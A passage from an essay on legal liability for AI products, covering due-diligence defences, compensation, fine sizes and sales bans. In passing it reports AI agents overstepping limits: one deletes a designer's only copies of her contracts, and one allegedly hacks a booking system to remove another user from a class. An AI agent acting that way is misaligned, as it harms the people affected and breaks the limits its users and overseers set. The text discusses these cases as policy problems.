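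The company can then try to prove due diligence. Suppose the developer changed the model without warning on Monday, the company's daily test revealed the problem on Tuesday morning, and the company switched off advice about doses that afternoon. If the officer's test also took place on Tuesday morning, the company should escape conviction. A company that had not tested the chatbot since its launch should be convicted. Courts could also look at how the product was built. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that the robustness of safeguards, human oversight and the choice of training constraints are evidence of whether a developer took reasonable care.

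Compensation should follow a different rule. If a customer takes too much paracetamol on the chatbot's advice and damages his liver, his injury is the same whether or not the chatbot was within its limit. Under the European directive, a court would ask whether the product was as safe as he was entitled to expect, and would treat compliance with safety rules as only one consideration. A disclaimer in the company's terms would not exclude liability, but the court might reduce the award if he had ignored the dose printed on the packet. It is reasonable to make a careful company pay such a claim, because it can spread the cost over all its customers, but convicting it of a crime would be harder to justify.

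### An agent that deletes the wrong files

A designer tells an AI agent to "clear out the old project files", meaning the rough drafts. The agent takes "old" to mean the finished work, which is also a natural reading, and deletes a folder that contains the only copies of her contracts.

The food model works poorly here because it is unclear what the customer demanded. Another customer might have given the same instruction and been pleased with the result. An officer could give the agent 1,000 instructions of this kind, but the markers would disagree about which deletions were mistakes, so the failure rate would depend as much on their opinions as on the agent's behaviour.

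*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that strict liability suits cases where an AI system works as a limited tool and causes harm through a defect. When a person and an AI system plan a task together over time, however, the court may need to examine what each contributed. If the record of their exchange is missing, strict liability serves the victim better. The company usually controls that record, so it should not benefit from failing to keep it.

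The law could regulate the deletion itself, which would avoid the question of what the designer meant. It could require an agent to keep deleted files recoverable for 30 days, or to get specific approval before destroying anything permanently. An officer could test either rule with worthless files in an ordinary account, and no one would have to interpret the instruction. The 30-day rule is probably better, because people who see many requests for approval soon stop reading them.

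Some cases involving loose instructions are easier to judge. In Australia, a user asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class (Axios). No sensible reading of his request would allow that. A rule against entering other people's systems without permission would cover this case, and strict liability would suit it much better than the case of the deleted contracts.

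Civil law might not help the designer. The European directive covers lost data only if the owner did not use it for professional purposes, so she could claim for her holiday photographs but not for her contracts. The AI LEAD Act would cover her financial loss, but she would still have to show that the agent was defective.

### What would a large company notice?

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would allow penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. A company with annual sales of $20 billion takes in that much in about nine hours. For the same company, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million, and the 7% maximum for banned practices, listed in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, would be $1.4 billion.

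These percentages suit large companies better than small ones. A model developer with a turnover of only €2 million could still face a fine of up to €15 million, although the AI Act also requires fines to be proportionate. A British law could set the maximum fine as a percentage of turnover alone.

The law would also need to define what counts as one offence. If it fined a company for each wrong answer, the total fine would depend on how many questions the officer happened to ask. The offence should be selling a product that exceeded the limit, and the fine should depend on how far the product exceeded the limit, how long it did so and how many people it was sold to.

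Another approach is to take away what the company gained. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites legal scholars who would make AI companies give up profits earned unjustly at other people's expense. That would be fair, but too weak on its own. Suppose a company saves £50 million a year by using a cheaper model and has a 34% chance of conviction each year, as in the earlier maths tutor example. If it only has to repay the £50 million when convicted, it still keeps an average of £33 million a year. The penalty would have to exceed about £147 million for the cheaper model to lose the company money on average.

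A fine of that size is too heavy for a company that only failed to prove it had taken care. The law could set a moderate fine for exceeding the limit and reserve the fine based on a multiple of the savings for cases where the prosecutor proves that the company knew, for example from records showing that it sent pupils to the cheaper model. A prison sentence should require proof that an individual was personally at fault, as it did under the 1899 Act.

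A regulator could also stop the company from selling the product for the use that failed until it passed a new test. For a company selling a homework tutor, a ban in the weeks before the summer exams might cost more than the fine, and the ban would protect pupils in the meantime. The company should be able to appeal quickly, because a mistaken ban could damage its business as much as a justified one.
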